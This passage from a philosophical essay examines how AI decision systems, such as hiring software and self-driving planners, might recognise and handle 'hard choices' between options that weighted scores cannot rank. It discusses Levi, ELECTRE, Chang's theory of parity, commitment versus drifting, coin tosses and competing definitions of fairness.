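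The philosopher Isaac Levi developed the idea for people whose values conflict. In his 1986 book, also called *Hard Choices*, someone who can't decide between two ways of valuing her options suspends judgement, as she might between two scientific theories. She treats both ways, and the compromises between them, as *permissible value functions*. An option is admissible if it is best under at least one of these functions.

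Levi's test is stricter than the unanimity rule. Cal, for example, scores 6.5 for productivity and 6 for teamwork. He beats Ana by 6.2 to 6.0 when the weight on productivity is 0.4, and he beats Ben by 6.3 to 6.2 when it is 0.6. Neither of them beats him under every permissible weight, so the unanimity rule keeps all three. But no weight makes Cal the best of the three, so Levi's test drops him. A manager who worries about weak points would want to see Cal's file, but whether she sees it depends on which of these rules the engineer chose.

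The French operations researcher Bernard Roy took a different approach with his ELECTRE methods, the first of which he published in 1968. These are outranking methods, which *Ethics2vec* (2025) explains compare options in pairs to determine which is preferred on a set of criteria. In a simple version, Ana outranks Ben if she passes two tests. The criteria on which she at least matches him must carry a large enough share of the total weight, and Ben must not be so far ahead on any other criterion that the firm would veto her. If only one of them outranks the other, that applicant is preferred. If each outranks the other, the result is indifference between them. If neither does, the result is an explicit verdict of "incomparable".

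Suppose the weights are 0.55 for productivity and 0.45 for teamwork, and the required share is 0.6. Ana leads only on productivity and Ben only on teamwork, so neither reaches 0.6 and they are incomparable. Raising Ana's teamwork score to 6 doesn't change this, because Ben still leads on teamwork. Later versions of ELECTRE can treat small gaps as negligible. If the firm ignores gaps of up to two points, Ana with a 6 counts as level with Ben on teamwork, so all the weight counts in her favour and she outranks him.

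The weights in ELECTRE work more like votes than exchange rates. Nobody has to say how many points of teamwork make up for a point of productivity, which is an advantage if there is no correct answer, but the firm has to choose a required share, a veto level and a negligible gap. Roy's term "incomparable" is also weaker than the philosophers' term. It means only that the criteria don't sufficiently support judging either applicant to be at least as good as the other. The applicants may be on a par, truly incomparable or just hard to judge.

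### Wang's ensemble and the Parity Model

Wang recommends an *ensemble* as the most promising way for AI agents to identify hard choices. The system keeps several objective functions with slightly different weights. If they all favour the same option, that option counts as better, and if they disagree, the choice counts as hard. Wang's proposal is conceptual and has no experiment to support it. For a plain weighted sum, the method would take almost no extra work, since a computer that already has Ana's two scores can calculate another total instantly. It could take far more work in reinforcement learning, where engineers may have to train a separate system for each set of weights.

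*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests language models against a closely related rule in tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments. The model should act if some action is acceptable under every admissible objective. If each objective allows some action but no action is acceptable under all of them, the model should ask the person a question whose answer determines the result. For Ana and Ben, the software would ask whether productivity deserves more than half the weight. The manager could answer this much faster than an open request for her views on hiring.

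Ruth Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead *AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model*, an Oxford project in the AI Security Institute's list of grants. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes it as a one-year project with simplified "toy" models. The team wants to build recruitment software that has explicit evaluative criteria and flags hard choices for the hiring committee. The committee would then clarify which values matter most in the situation, and its answer would shape both the appointment and the algorithm's later behaviour. The team is also prototyping an app in which a language model helps people with personal decisions. The app identifies whether a choice is hard, takes the user through the values at stake and asks for possible commitments.

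The project page reports no results, and the team does not appear to have published any as of October 2026. So it is unclear how the software distinguishes a hard choice from a tie or a lack of information, or how often it does so correctly. A useful first test would be to give it the three versions of Ana.

### Who chooses the range and where it ends

A firm that replaces one weight with a range has to justify two numbers instead of one, though the two may be easier to justify. Managers who would argue at length over 0.5 and 0.55 might quickly agree that 0.1 is far too low. But whoever sets the range also decides which cases reach a person. If the firm narrows the range to between 0.52 and 0.6, Ana beats Ben at every weight in it, even with her original scores, and no person reviews the case. If one manager insists that 0.2 is reasonable and the others give way, the case goes to a person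 even when Ana has 6 for teamwork, because at 0.2 Ben beats her by 7.4 to 6.6.

The firm could try to infer the range of weights from its records. *Ethics2vec* assumes that when someone endorses an automatic agent's decisions, those decisions are the best ones under that person's own weights. Each endorsement then rules out some of that person's possible weights. In the same way, two of the firm's earlier hiring choices left only weights between one third and 0.6.

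Unfortunately, a range of this kind measures what the software hasn't yet learned, so it shrinks as the records grow, even if the managers' disagreement remains just as reasonable. A permissible range should shrink only when someone finds a reason to reject a weight. If the firm confuses the two, its software will refer fewer and fewer cases to people simply because it has been running for longer.

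Another difficulty is that a tenth of a point can turn a hard case into a clear one at the edge of the range. If Ana scores 9 for productivity and 5.3 for teamwork, she loses to Ben by 6.78 to 6.8 at a weight of 0.4, so the case is hard. If she scores 5.4 for teamwork, she wins by 6.84 to 6.8 at that weight, and she also wins at every other weight in the range. Chang's argument about careers relied on the idea that a single dollar can't turn the worse career into the better one. It is almost as hard to believe that a tenth of a point always separates "neither is better" from "Ana is better".

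The software could report degrees instead, as Hájek and Rabinowicz's theory suggests. At 5.3 for teamwork, Ana wins under more than 98 per cent of the range of weights. That is informative, but the firm still has to decide whether to send her case to the manager, and with any cut-off, a tiny difference in score can change that decision. A simple majority would be the worst cut-off. Ana's lead changes in a straight line as the weight changes, so she wins under more than half of the range exactly when she wins at its midpoint. If all the weights count equally, a majority rule therefore gives the same verdict as a single weight of 0.5.

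A sharp cutoff does little harm as a rule for deciding which files a manager reads. Speed limits are sharp cutoffs too, and nobody thinks driving becomes dangerous at exactly 51 kilometres an hour. The cutoff is a problem only if the firm claims that Ana really becomes better than Ben when her teamwork score passes 5.33.

### What a split verdict shows

When permissible weights give different verdicts, the software can't determine why. *Parity versus Ignorance* lists incomparability, parity, vagueness and ignorance as rival explanations of hard choices, and each is compatible with the same scores.

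In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that some of the most sophisticated designs already allow for uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy. She thinks hard choices are distinct from all of these and need a new approach. A machine that followed her theory would therefore have to distinguish parity from those three, which a range of weights alone can't do.

The firm can sort some of the hard cases by making enquiries. Suppose the manager finds out that the new employee will work alone for most of the week, and everyone now agrees that productivity should get a weight of at least 0.55. Ana then wins, and the case was hard only because the firm didn't know enough about the job. If the range is still as wide after all sensible enquiries, ordinary ignorance becomes a less plausible explanation. But an epistemicist thinks that some ignorance is incurable, and no further enquiry could distinguish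 it from parity.

Most firms may not need to know which philosopher is right. A manager who knows that reasonable weights produce different rankings, and that more research won't help, can conclude that the software's total is no reason to prefer Ana. The philosophical question matters to her only if parity calls for a different response from the other possibilities, as Chang argues it does.

### Halting, committing and drifting

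People already supervise machines by starting autonomous weapons, cancelling their attacks, entering weights by hand, or answering questions from software that is uncertain about its goal. Chang would involve people according to how the options compare. The machine would make easy choices itself, but when it recognised a hard one, it would halt and leave the choice to a person. Wang quotes her proposal to halt, but disputes it.

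Chang thinks the person can then either *commit* or *drift*. Cheng reports Chang's example of someone choosing between Harry, Tom and Dick. To commit to Harry is to put oneself behind something about him, which makes him more valuable as a partner than before and the best person to spend one's life with. To drift is to choose Harry intentionally without committing to a life with him, so he remains on a par with the others. Chang calls the reason that a commitment creates *will-based*, because it comes from the person's will and not from the options.

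A commitment also affects later choices. Suppose the manager commits the firm to productivity and so hires Ana, and the software then drops every productivity weight of 0.5 or less. The next time candidates like Ana and Ben apply, the one like Ana wins under every remaining weight, so the software does not halt.

If the manager only drifted towards Ana, perhaps because Ana's file was on top, the software shouldn't drop any weights. But the record of the decision looks the same whether she drifted or made a commitment. The software would have to prompt the manager to say whether she meant to commit the firm to anything, which she might not know, and if so, to what. She may have committed only to Ana and have no view about the next productive applicant.

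In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer suggested that a machine that ignores parity would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang asked him to imagine well-meaning parents who decide that their child should be a doctor, marry a certain person and move to a certain city. None of these choices has to be bad, but a child who always obeys becomes the version of himself that his parents want. Chang worries about people who let AI take the parents' place.

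This is a good reason to keep people involved in choosing their own careers. Kozlovski extends the idea to companies and whole societies, and says that in hard choices we are "not detectives but authors". Kozlovski thinks an algorithm could easily give us an answer in such cases, but that we would lose the power to shape who we are. A firm can care about its character too, but it probably gives up little of that character when software makes a routine choice, such as between two suppliers of printer paper.

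According to Cheng, Chang allows that machines can predict how we would commit, but holds that human and machine values diverge unless a person actually commits. If Chang's theory is right, correctly predicting that the manager would commit to productivity doesn't make Ana the better hire, because the manager hasn't yet made the commitment that would make her better. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, gives AI the smaller role of helping people create their own will-based reasons. The app from Chang's team would do something similar. A designer would have to be careful, because an app that lists three possible commitments may steer people away from a fourth.

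### Whether a machine may toss a coin

The simplest alternative to halting is to choose at random. Chang holds that tossing a coin is always "intrinsically" permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, but never in hard choices. "Intrinsically" here means on the basis of how the options relate to one another. Saving time or pleasing others would be an extrinsic basis, so she can still allow a coin toss when someone is in a hurry.

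In Wang's holiday example, someone finds it hard to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona and picks Lisbon arbitrarily. She doesn't seem to have done anything wrong. Chang could say that she has extrinsic permission to choose this way because a holiday isn't worth more of her time. But tossing a coin still seems fine even if she has a free afternoon and enjoys thinking about travel. How the two cities compare gives her no reason against the toss, though it would if Lisbon were clearly worse.

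The claim looks even weaker when the options are trivial, because most people would find nothing odd about flipping a coin to choose between them. Chang's examples of hard choices include cereal or a doughnut, and Cherwell's interviewer reports that even between a chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream it "does not seem right that we should simply flip a coin".

Chang has a better case when people are judging rather than choosing, as Jack and Jill were with Mozart and Michelangelo. But the traveller already thinks that neither city is better, and she uses the coin only to decide where to go.

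Drifting causes Chang a further problem. Someone who drifts chooses one of two options without having more reason to choose it, as does someone who tosses a coin. Chang told Cherwell that drifting "would be a shame", but according to the interview, choosing either of two options that are on a par would not be irrational. If drifting is merely a shame, it is hard to see why a coin toss should be impermissible. She might reply that a drifter still chooses for herself, while someone who tosses a coin hands the choice over. But the traveller chose to use the coin and can ignore the result.

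Careers are different, and many people would share Chang's discomfort with choosing one by coin toss. Someone who becomes a lawyer because a coin landed heads seems to have missed something, perhaps the commitment that will matter every working day for years. But she could still make that commitment after the toss. The discomfort shows that commitment is valuable in important choices, which is a weaker claim than the one about coins.

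People seem to choose randomly in some hard cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes two-stage theories of choice, which explain a variety of human behaviour. In these theories, a person first rules out every option that another one beats, then picks from the rest by a secondary criterion, often with an element of chance. According to a media release from Harvard's Ash Center, people in earlier research chose roughly at random when they were undecided, whereas AI models expressed anguish about a dilemma and then chose the same option consistently. These findings suggest that a machine which tossed a coin would resemble undecided people more closely than one which always picked Ana, though they don't establish that coin tosses are permissible.

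Choosing at random has some practical advantages in hiring. Coin tosses would give the firm roughly equal numbers of people like Ana and people like Ben, which a fixed weight does not. They would also give Ana and Ben equal chances, which may be the fairest treatment when neither has the better claim.

But a machine that chooses by coin toss needs to remember what it has given up, so that it can refuse anything worse. Suppose a traveller has a ticket to Lisbon with breakfast included. One coin toss leads her to swap it for a ticket to Barcelona, and another leads her to swap that for a ticket to Lisbon without breakfast. Neither option was better in either swap, yet she ends up with something worse than she had at the start. A trajectory planner also needs to take account of its earlier choices, since a car that tossed a new coin at every moment might weave between two equally good ways round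 an obstacle. The planner of Said and colleagues already penalises a path for departing from the one chosen a moment earlier, which would help the car keep to its first choice.

### Time, money and authority

Wang objects to halting mainly because it is slow and expensive. A car can't wait while its passenger reflects on risk and progress, and a firm that buys software to save its managers' time won't want software that keeps interrupting them. Chang concedes to Cherwell that the fix is "going to be expensive" but thinks designers should make it anyway. However, she is referring to the cost of redesigning the models, and the cost of interrupting people would continue for as long as the models were in use.

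The amount of work this leaves for people depends on how many options survive. If two hundred people apply for a post, there are 19,900 pairs, and a great many may be hard cases. But the manager only needs to see the applicants whom no other applicant beats under every permissible weight, and there may be just four or five of them. Ordinary hiring is therefore a promising place to try Chang's proposal.

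Laitinen and Sahlgren raise a different objection, about who is entitled to commit. People have *normative powers*, which are abilities to create reasons or duties by an act of will. Someone who promises to help a friend move house on Saturday has a duty that she didn't have before. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots have no such powers because they lack the kind of will and personal autonomy that others ought to respect, so a robot gives nobody a new reason by doing one thing rather than another.

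They don't think the robot's designers can fill the gap. If a designer programs a robot always to choose P over R, the robot never recognises the choice as hard. New hard cases also appear, for example between P and an improved R. The firm that commits to productivity and keeps only the weights above 0.5 meets such a case. Ana now beats Ben, but if Ben's productivity rises from 5 to 5.5, he beats her at weights just above 0.5 and loses to her at 0.6, so the firm has a hard case again.

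Laitinen and Sahlgren's more serious doubt is whether designers have the authority to make these choices at all. Only the chair can run a meeting, and nobody can make the meeting's decisions in advance. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine has power over an election, but not the voters' power to decide it. Users are better placed than designers, because the choice may be theirs to make. But a robot that chooses for itself isn't carrying out its user's choice, and any settings the user enters beforehand can lead to new hard cases. A delivery robot could stop and phone its user, but it would then be less autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that if a vehicle affects other people's lives, perhaps those people should have a say too.

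How much this objection matters depends on the case. A hiring manager usually has the authority to decide what her firm stands for when it fills a new post, so the software is right to refer Ana and Ben to her. A car's passenger can commit herself to arriving late, but she has no obvious authority to decide on a cyclist's behalf how much room he should have, and asking her would not give her that authority.

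A firm can still be better off making a commitment that settles some hard cases but creates new ones, just as a promise can be worth making although it may clash with another promise later. But the example with Ben shows that a few early commitments would not let the software run by itself forever.

### The Resolution Problem

An agent that could identify every hard choice would still face what Wang calls the *Resolution Problem*. People can resolve a hard choice by deliberating, and in doing so they may change what they are aiming at. Sartre's student might come to see himself mainly as a son, and stay with his mother for that reason. Wang argues that an AI agent can pick an option, but that no known technique lets it resolve the choice, because it can't change its own goals autonomously.

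An engineer could try to imitate a resolution by having the agent toss a coin when some weights favour Ana and others favour Ben. If Ana wins the toss, the agent drops every weight that favoured Ben and from then on behaves as if it had committed itself to productivity. Wang could object that the agent hasn't changed its goals autonomously, since the designer wrote the rule and the coin determined which weights to drop.

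It is hard to say what a person adds. On Chang's theory, the reasons the options provide don't favour either one before someone commits, so the commitment can't simply follow from them. From outside, the commitment may look rather like the agent's coin toss and its new, narrower range of weights. Laitinen and Sahlgren would say that the difference is one of authority, because other people have to respect what a person makes of her own life but not what a robot picks. That is plausible for present machines, but it doesn't support Chang's stronger view, reported by Cheng, that machines can never replicate this part of human agency. To defend that view, she would need to show that no machine could ever have the relevant kind of will.

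Many systems are better without the ability to resolve hard choices, although Wang urges researchers to rethink machine autonomy. If hiring software could commit itself to productivity, the firm would have to keep checking whether the software's aims still matched its own. A car with two equally acceptable ways round a parked van only needs to take one and keep to it.

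## Whether the choice of weights is contestable, subjective or arbitrary

Someone has to set the weights, or the range of them, and people who dislike the result often call it subjective or arbitrary. Those are different complaints, and neither follows from the fact that people disagree. If the firm sets the weight for productivity at 0.55, a critic could be making any of four claims about that number.

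| Claim | What it means for the weight of 0.55 |
|---|---|
| Disagreement | Reasonable people would choose other numbers |
| Dependence on attitudes | The right number depends on what somebody wants or cares about |
| No settling fact | Nothing about the post, the applicants or anything else makes 0.55 correct and 0.5 incorrect |
| Arbitrariness | Any other number would have been just as good |

The weights are *contestable* if reasonable people disagree about them and neither facts nor calculation can settle the disagreement. They are *subjective* if they depend on someone's attitudes, and *arbitrary* only if any other weights would have been just as good.

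### Why arbitrariness doesn't follow

Reasonable people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer. Two experienced radiologists might disagree about whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and a surgeon who treated both answers as equally good would eventually harm a patient. Epistemicists think questions about weights also have correct answers, even when reasonable people disagree about them.

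Weights can also depend on people's attitudes without being arbitrary. How heavily a self-driving car should weigh gentle acceleration depends partly on how much its passenger minds being thrown about. If she gets carsick easily, a low weight is a mistake, and the engineer can't defend it by saying that comfort is subjective.

Even when no fact settles the choice of weights, some choices can be better than others. The first three claims in the table are all plausible about the voting age. People disagree about it, the answer may depend on what citizens want from elections, and no fact makes 18 correct and 17 or 19 incorrect. But a country that let only people over 60 vote would be making a serious mistake. The firm's choice of weights is similar, since the easy comparison of Ana with Eve already rules some weights out.

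A manager can choose an acceptable weight for a bad reason, even if a critic is right that any weight within the permissible range is as good as any other. If she chooses 0.45 over 0.55 because it gets her nephew the job, her colleagues can object without showing that 0.45 is wrong. They can also object if she uses 0.45 for her nephew and 0.55 for everyone else.

### Whether Chang thinks hard comparisons are subjective

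Chang's hard comparisons need not be matters of taste, though her best-known example, which is about dessert, can suggest otherwise. The diner has the last word on the pie and the sorbet because the question is how they taste to her. But, as Goodman explains, Chang uses the example to rule out ignorance, and it doesn't follow that every hard comparison is about someone's tastes. When Chang's hiring committee compares Aye and Bea, a member's fondness for logic has no effect on how much philosophical talent either candidate has shown.

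For Chang, being on a par is a relation between two options, just as being better is. If Ana and Ben are on a par, that is a fact about how they compare, and the manager could get it wrong. She might like Ana and wrongly think her the better hire, or she might call the case hard because she hasn't read Ben's file properly. The fact that they are on a par settles how they compare but not whom to hire, so it is slightly misleading to say that on Chang's view no fact settles the comparison.

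Attitudes matter at the next stage, when committing to an option can create a new reason for it. This power is limited, because the manager can't make Eve a better hire than Ana by committing the firm to Eve.

Two managers with identical applicants and identical posts could have different reasons because they had made different commitments. This does not seem to make hard choices subjective, since two people who have made different promises also have different reasons, and few of us would conclude that keeping a promise is a matter of taste.

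Goodman presents most of this accurately, but says in a note that fairness, unlike accuracy, "is not an objective measure". Chang would agree if this means only that fairness has no unit. But her theory doesn't support the stronger reading, that comparisons of fairness are not objective, because two definitions of fairness could be on a par whatever anyone felt about them.

### What a formula cannot settle

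Chang usually discusses a choice made by a single person or committee, whereas the designers of an AI system make choices that affect many people they never meet. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) illustrates the problem with a dispute about Amazon's face recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filled a database with publicly available arrest photographs and searched it for members of Congress. Of the members the software wrongly matched, 40 per cent were people of colour, a disproportionate share. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a risky use.

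A confidence threshold is how sure the police's matching software must be before it reports a match. A lower threshold produces more false matches and a higher one misses more real ones, so whoever sets it is in effect trading one kind of error against the other. Further tests could show how many errors of each kind the software makes at every setting, but not how many wrongly matched innocent people are acceptable for each suspect the police find.

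Dobbe and colleagues think that Amazon and the ACLU also disagreed about whom the software should protect. Amazon focused on its customers and its agreements with them, while the ACLU focused on the public, especially people whom a false match could seriously hurt. No measurement of accuracy could settle whose protection came first.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) concludes that mathematical formalism alone cannot remove the vagueness in what people mean by a "safe" system. This seems right, because a formula calculates a result from a list of criteria and their weights but can't show that the list is right. If an engineer wrote a second formula to choose the list, somebody would have to choose the criteria for that formula too.

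They use "vagueness" much more broadly than Chang does, counting epistemicism and incomparability as approaches to vagueness alongside the view that words are vague. They match each approach to a way of getting feedback about a system:

| View | Feedback it favours |
|---|---|
| There is a precise answer that nobody knows yet | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Values are too varied for any one scheme | Refusing the system |
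| Communities use words such as "fair" differently | Checking for equitable outcomes |

They think that designers need all of these. The pairings are fairly loose, however. For example, an epistemicist might think that teamwork has a correct weight and that people's choices are a terrible guide to it.

### Choices of value at each stage

The 2020 paper examines a system's design, training and deployment for these choices. The 2021 paper replaces those stages with featurisation, optimisation and integration, and adds a first stage in which people decide what the system is for and who should have a say in it.

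*Featurisation* is the choice of what the system represents. Suppose the firm's application form has no line for training junior colleagues. That work then has a weight of zero, although nobody discussed that number, and adjusting the other weights can't reward it. Dobbe and colleagues call a system like this underfeaturised. A system can also be misfeaturised, for instance by treating a count of sales as productivity. Dobbe and colleagues add that if people still can't agree about what to include, not building the system should remain an option.

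*Optimisation* includes setting and adjusting the weights. Designers have to divide their time between checking that the system meets its specification and checking that it works safely where people will use it. The firm's software might reproduce the managers' past rankings almost perfectly and still rank applicants from abroad badly, because the records contain so few of them. A designer with one week left also makes a value choice when deciding whether to look for that problem or improve the average result.

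*Integration* is about what happens once an organisation runs the system. The main question is whether people can leave (exit) or complain effectively (voice). An applicant who dislikes a firm's weights can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if every large employer in town has bought the same software. People who walk past a police camera can't leave, so they need an effective way to complain.

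Dobbe and colleagues take their account of complaint from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who sees dissent as the kind of feedback particular to modern democracies. Dissent has to do more than supply another data point. If an applicant rates the process two stars out of five, the firm can feed the rating into its software and adjust the weights. But suppose she says that the firm shouldn't count sales at all because the best sales areas always go to the same people. The firm can meet that objection only by dropping or redefining the criterion, so someone with the power to change the form has to read it.

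Dobbe and colleagues also suggest that designers settle in advance any disagreement that would stop the system from operating, and leave the rest to the people it affects. A car needs some weight on progress before it can drive anywhere, whereas the firm could leave its range of weights open for the hiring committee to narrow. The framework is conceptual, though, and they don't test whether channels for dissent have improved any actual system.

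### From one person's dilemma to a conflict between groups

Chang developed parity for an individual or an authority weighing options. Dobbe and colleagues openly reinterpret it for groups with different interests and unequal power. A hard choice then becomes political, because whoever controls the design can settle it in their own favour.

The main advantage of this change is that it includes the people affected by the weights. It is natural to tell a manager who faces a hard choice about her own career to decide what she stands for. But when the designer of a car's planner faces a hard choice between passengers' time and cyclists' safety, the same advice lets the designer commit other people to a risk.

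The argument also holds if parity doesn't exist. In the 2020 paper, Dobbe and colleagues say they adopt Chang's view as a lens and not as a superior philosophical position. Even if one weight were correct but nobody could tell which, it would still matter who got to choose.

But a conflict between groups is different from a hard case. Suppose the firm's managers are sure that productivity deserves a weight of 0.6, and the new employee's future colleagues are sure that it deserves 0.4. The managers then think Ana is clearly better, and the colleagues think Ben is clearly better. Nobody finds the choice hard, but software that uses the range from 0.4 to 0.6 will still report a hard case, just as it would for a single manager torn between the two weights.

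The torn manager needs time to think, and perhaps a commitment, while the two groups need a fair way to settle their dispute. Compromising on 0.5 produces a tie that neither group thinks is right. If the managers impose 0.6 because they pay for the software, they get their way without answering their colleagues' arguments.

One side in a conflict may also be wrong. If a landlord keeps a deposit that he owes to a tenant, the two have opposing interests and unequal power, but their claims are not on a par, and the tenant should get her money back. Treating every such conflict as a hard choice gives the landlord's claim more respect than it deserves. The Amazon dispute could be similar, since nothing in it shows that a customer's contract and a stranger's protection from false matches are on a par.

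A proposal from 2022 would use parity more narrowly, within *value-sensitive design*. In this method, originally from Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, designers work out which values a product affects and consult the people it affects. Some designers survey those people to find features that most of them want and features that even a few of them strongly oppose. But a popular feature may still be bad. Under the 2022 proposal, designers would first discard the options that are worse than others. If the remaining options were on a par, none would be a wrong choice, and designers could then use people's preferences to choose between them.

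The preferences would count as a group's commitment, so it matters which group the designers ask. Users might each choose how varied their own news feed should be, for example, but the public or its government might have to make a choice that could change a whole society. Using surveys only to choose among options that are on a par seems sensible, because it prevents a majority from voting for something plainly unjust. But somebody still has to judge which options are on a par. If the designers do that alone, they decide what everyone else may vote on, and the people who stand to lose may well disagree that the options are on a par.

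### Whether rival definitions of fairness are on a par

Goodman applies Chang's theory to how designers of hiring software choose a definition of fairness, a choice they can't avoid. Researchers have proposed more than twenty mathematical definitions. Under *equal opportunity*, good candidates from each group should have the same chance of selection. *Demographic parity*, which is unrelated to Chang's parity, requires the software to select the same proportion of each group. Other definitions require a score to mean the same thing for every group.

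An example shows how these definitions conflict. The firm's software estimates each applicant's chance of doing well, and the firm hires everyone with an estimate of 80 per cent. The estimates are accurate for both age groups.

| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 80 per cent | 75 | 25 |
| Estimate of 20 per cent | 25 | 75 |
| Would do well | 65 | 35 |
| Would do well and get hired | 60 | 20 |

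The software is fair in the sense that a score means the same for both groups. But the firm hires 92 per cent of the younger applicants who would do well and only 57 per cent of the older ones, which violates equal opportunity. It also hires 75 younger people and 25 older ones, which violates demographic parity. If it hired 50 from each group, it would have to take older applicants with an estimate of 20 per cent and reject younger ones with an estimate of 80 per cent.

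Goodman cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that several fairness conditions are incompatible in general. Goodman also counts fairness among the concepts that the philosopher W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested", meaning that people can keep disputing them with good arguments and never settle the matter. In disputes about whether vaccines cause autism, by contrast, one side is simply misinformed. Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, and that people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it.

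As with the voting age, no definition is obviously right, but Goodman accepts that some are obviously wrong, such as one on which men get all the jobs.

The step from incompatibility to parity is much weaker. If two definitions conflict, it follows only that the firm can't satisfy both. The firm also can't give a single post to both Ana and Eve, yet that choice is easy. Essential contestedness doesn't establish parity either, because people could go on disputing with good arguments even if one definition were better. To show that two definitions are on a par, Goodman would need something like the small improvement argument. Suppose the firm finds that neither equal opportunity nor demographic parity is the fairer standard for its hiring. If a slightly better version of one still didn't seem fairer than the other, that would at least rule out a tie.

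Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, make the related objection that fairness itself may favour one way of resolving these conflicts, which it would not do if they were purely hard choices. Fairness may require the firm to give priority to whoever is worst off, and the firm would then have a reason to choose one definition before anyone commits to anything. They treat the rival definitions as candidates for the best conception of fairness, which researchers can test, compare and improve on.

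They also point out that some of the conflicts depend on present circumstances. In the example, the definitions clash because more of the younger applicants would do well. If good training closed that gap, so that both groups had the same spread of estimates, the firm could satisfy all three definitions at once. A firm that treated the conflict as permanent might commit to one definition and never consider the training.

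Their objection shows that Goodman's conclusion doesn't follow, not that it is false. Priority for the worst off is a disputed principle, and a dispute about it could be a hard case too. Probably some choices between definitions are hard and others have a better answer once we know what the software is for.

### Job candidates with "roughly the same qualifications"

Sahlgren and Laitinen also examine the comparison of candidates itself, using the example of a technology company that wants to hire an ethicist. Alex and Bill are academic philosophers, while Connie is a computer scientist with industry experience. The software ranks Alex slightly above Bill, perhaps because Alex has published one more paper. The recruiters wonder whether the software could, even in principle, rank Alex against Connie.

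An epistemicist can accept an exact ranking in principle, but a believer in parity needs one that leaves some pairs unordered. Sahlgren and Laitinen add a third view, from Nien-hê Hsieh, that some values are *clumpy*. A clumpy value sorts things into groups, much as grades sort essays, and everything in the same group is exactly equal. If the software scores Alex 0.90 and Bill 0.89, both could still be top candidates and therefore equally worth hiring.

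Clumpiness preserves trichotomy, and it explains why one more publication often makes no difference. But if Alex and an improved Alex fall into the same clump, they count as equally good hires, even though the improved Alex is no worse in any respect and better in one. Hsieh can say that a finer set of clumps would separate them. The recruiters then have to decide how fine the clumps should be, and that choice seems as contestable as the choice of weights.

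These views have legal consequences. According to Sahlgren and Laitinen, Finnish law lets an employer favour someone from an underrepresented group among applicants with "roughly the same qualifications". If any difference in score makes one applicant better qualified, an employer who uses this rule often hires the worse-qualified applicant and needs another reason, such as equality, to justify the choice. If the two applicants are on a par or in the same clump, neither is worse qualified.

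Sahlgren and Laitinen set three conditions for this sort of favouring, which they call positive action. The employer must judge everyone by the same criteria, the person hired must be good enough for the post, and the two applicants must be roughly equal. Common methods for correcting bias in software don't meet all of these conditions. Some use a different pass mark or a different model for each group, so they don't judge everyone by the same criteria. Another method, which changes a rejection to an acceptance for people just below the pass mark, comes closer but has no rule for two applicants competing for one post.

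A range of weights could supply that rule. When the software reports a hard case, the firm could choose whichever applicant belongs to the underrepresented group, and the software would have assessed both applicants by the same criteria and weights. But a narrower range produces fewer hard cases, so whoever sets the range would also be deciding how often the law can be used.

Similar disputes arise over *individual fairness*, the principle that software should treat similar people similarly. Applying it requires a measure of how similar two applicants are. Will Fleisher objects that such a measure has to combine moral values that lack a common unit, and that the people who judge similarity may be biased. Sahlgren and Laitinen suggest adding more judges, in the hope that their biases differ. That helps if they do, but if all the judges undervalue career breaks, adding more will only make the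 mistake look more reliable.

### Whether there are no correct weights

*The Specification Trap* goes further and claims that values with no common measure have no correct weights. Its example is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. Any set of weights will sometimes sacrifice something important. The paper concludes that adding up weighted values arbitrarily suppresses the conflict between them.

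The sacrifice doesn't show that the weights are wrong, since a surgeon can be right to amputate a leg to save a patient's life. Even if no single set of weights is correct, a moderator who gave factual accuracy no weight would be mistaken. The paper's argument may well show that weights for content moderation are contestable, but it doesn't show that they are arbitrary.

An engineer might keep every Pareto-optimal option and put off the choice of weights. *The Specification Trap* reasonably replies that the system must eventually pick one option, and can do so only by applying a hidden weighting, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. The paper also argues that writing down a higher-level rule for resolving conflicts between values doesn't help, because people disagree about such rules in the same way.

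It mainly objects to specifications that nobody can revise any longer. It accepts that fixed rules are often adequate for limited tools that people supervise. The danger comes when a more independent system keeps applying them in a world it has helped to change. This part of the argument is more convincing, and it holds even if correct weights exist. A firm could have had the right weight for teamwork ten years ago and need a different one now that half its staff work from home.

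### Weights that people can see

Defenders of explicit weights can accept much of this criticism. They can agree that the choice of 0.55 is a contestable value judgement and reply that a panel without a formula also makes value judgements, but ones that nobody can see. *The Specification Trap* comes close to this reply when it discusses Constitutional AI, a method that trains a language model on written principles. If the principles are "be helpful" and "be harmless", the model still has to balance them, and the paper treats hiding that balance inside a neural network as worse than stating it openly.

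Suppose a panel of managers discusses two candidates and hires Ana over Ben. If the panel weighs and adds the criteria, suppose this choice requires a weight on productivity above 0.5. The next day, the panel prefers a candidate who scores 4 for productivity and 9 for teamwork to one who scores 8 and 6. That choice requires a weight on productivity below about 0.43, so no single weight fits both decisions. The panel may have had a good reason, such as a difference between the two posts, or it may have favoured the second winner because of the school he attended. Without scores and weights, people are unlikely to notice that the two decisions need explaining.

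If the firm publishes a weight of 0.55, Ben can work out how narrowly he lost and see that he would have won with any weight below 0.5. He can argue that the post involves more collaboration than the weight implies. A regulator can check that the firm used the same weight for everyone and calculate who would have got the job under other weights. Some transplant services publish their scoring formulas, so patients and doctors can criticise them in the same way.

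This is a strong defence of writing the weights down, but a weaker defence of choosing by the weighted score alone. A panel could publish its weights and still treat Ana and Ben as a hard case. It could also publish a range, which would give Ben a more honest picture of how much the result depended on a disputed choice. Publishing the weights also has limits, since Ben can see the 0.55 without learning that "productivity" means sales, or that the firm never thought of scoring how well he trains junior staff.

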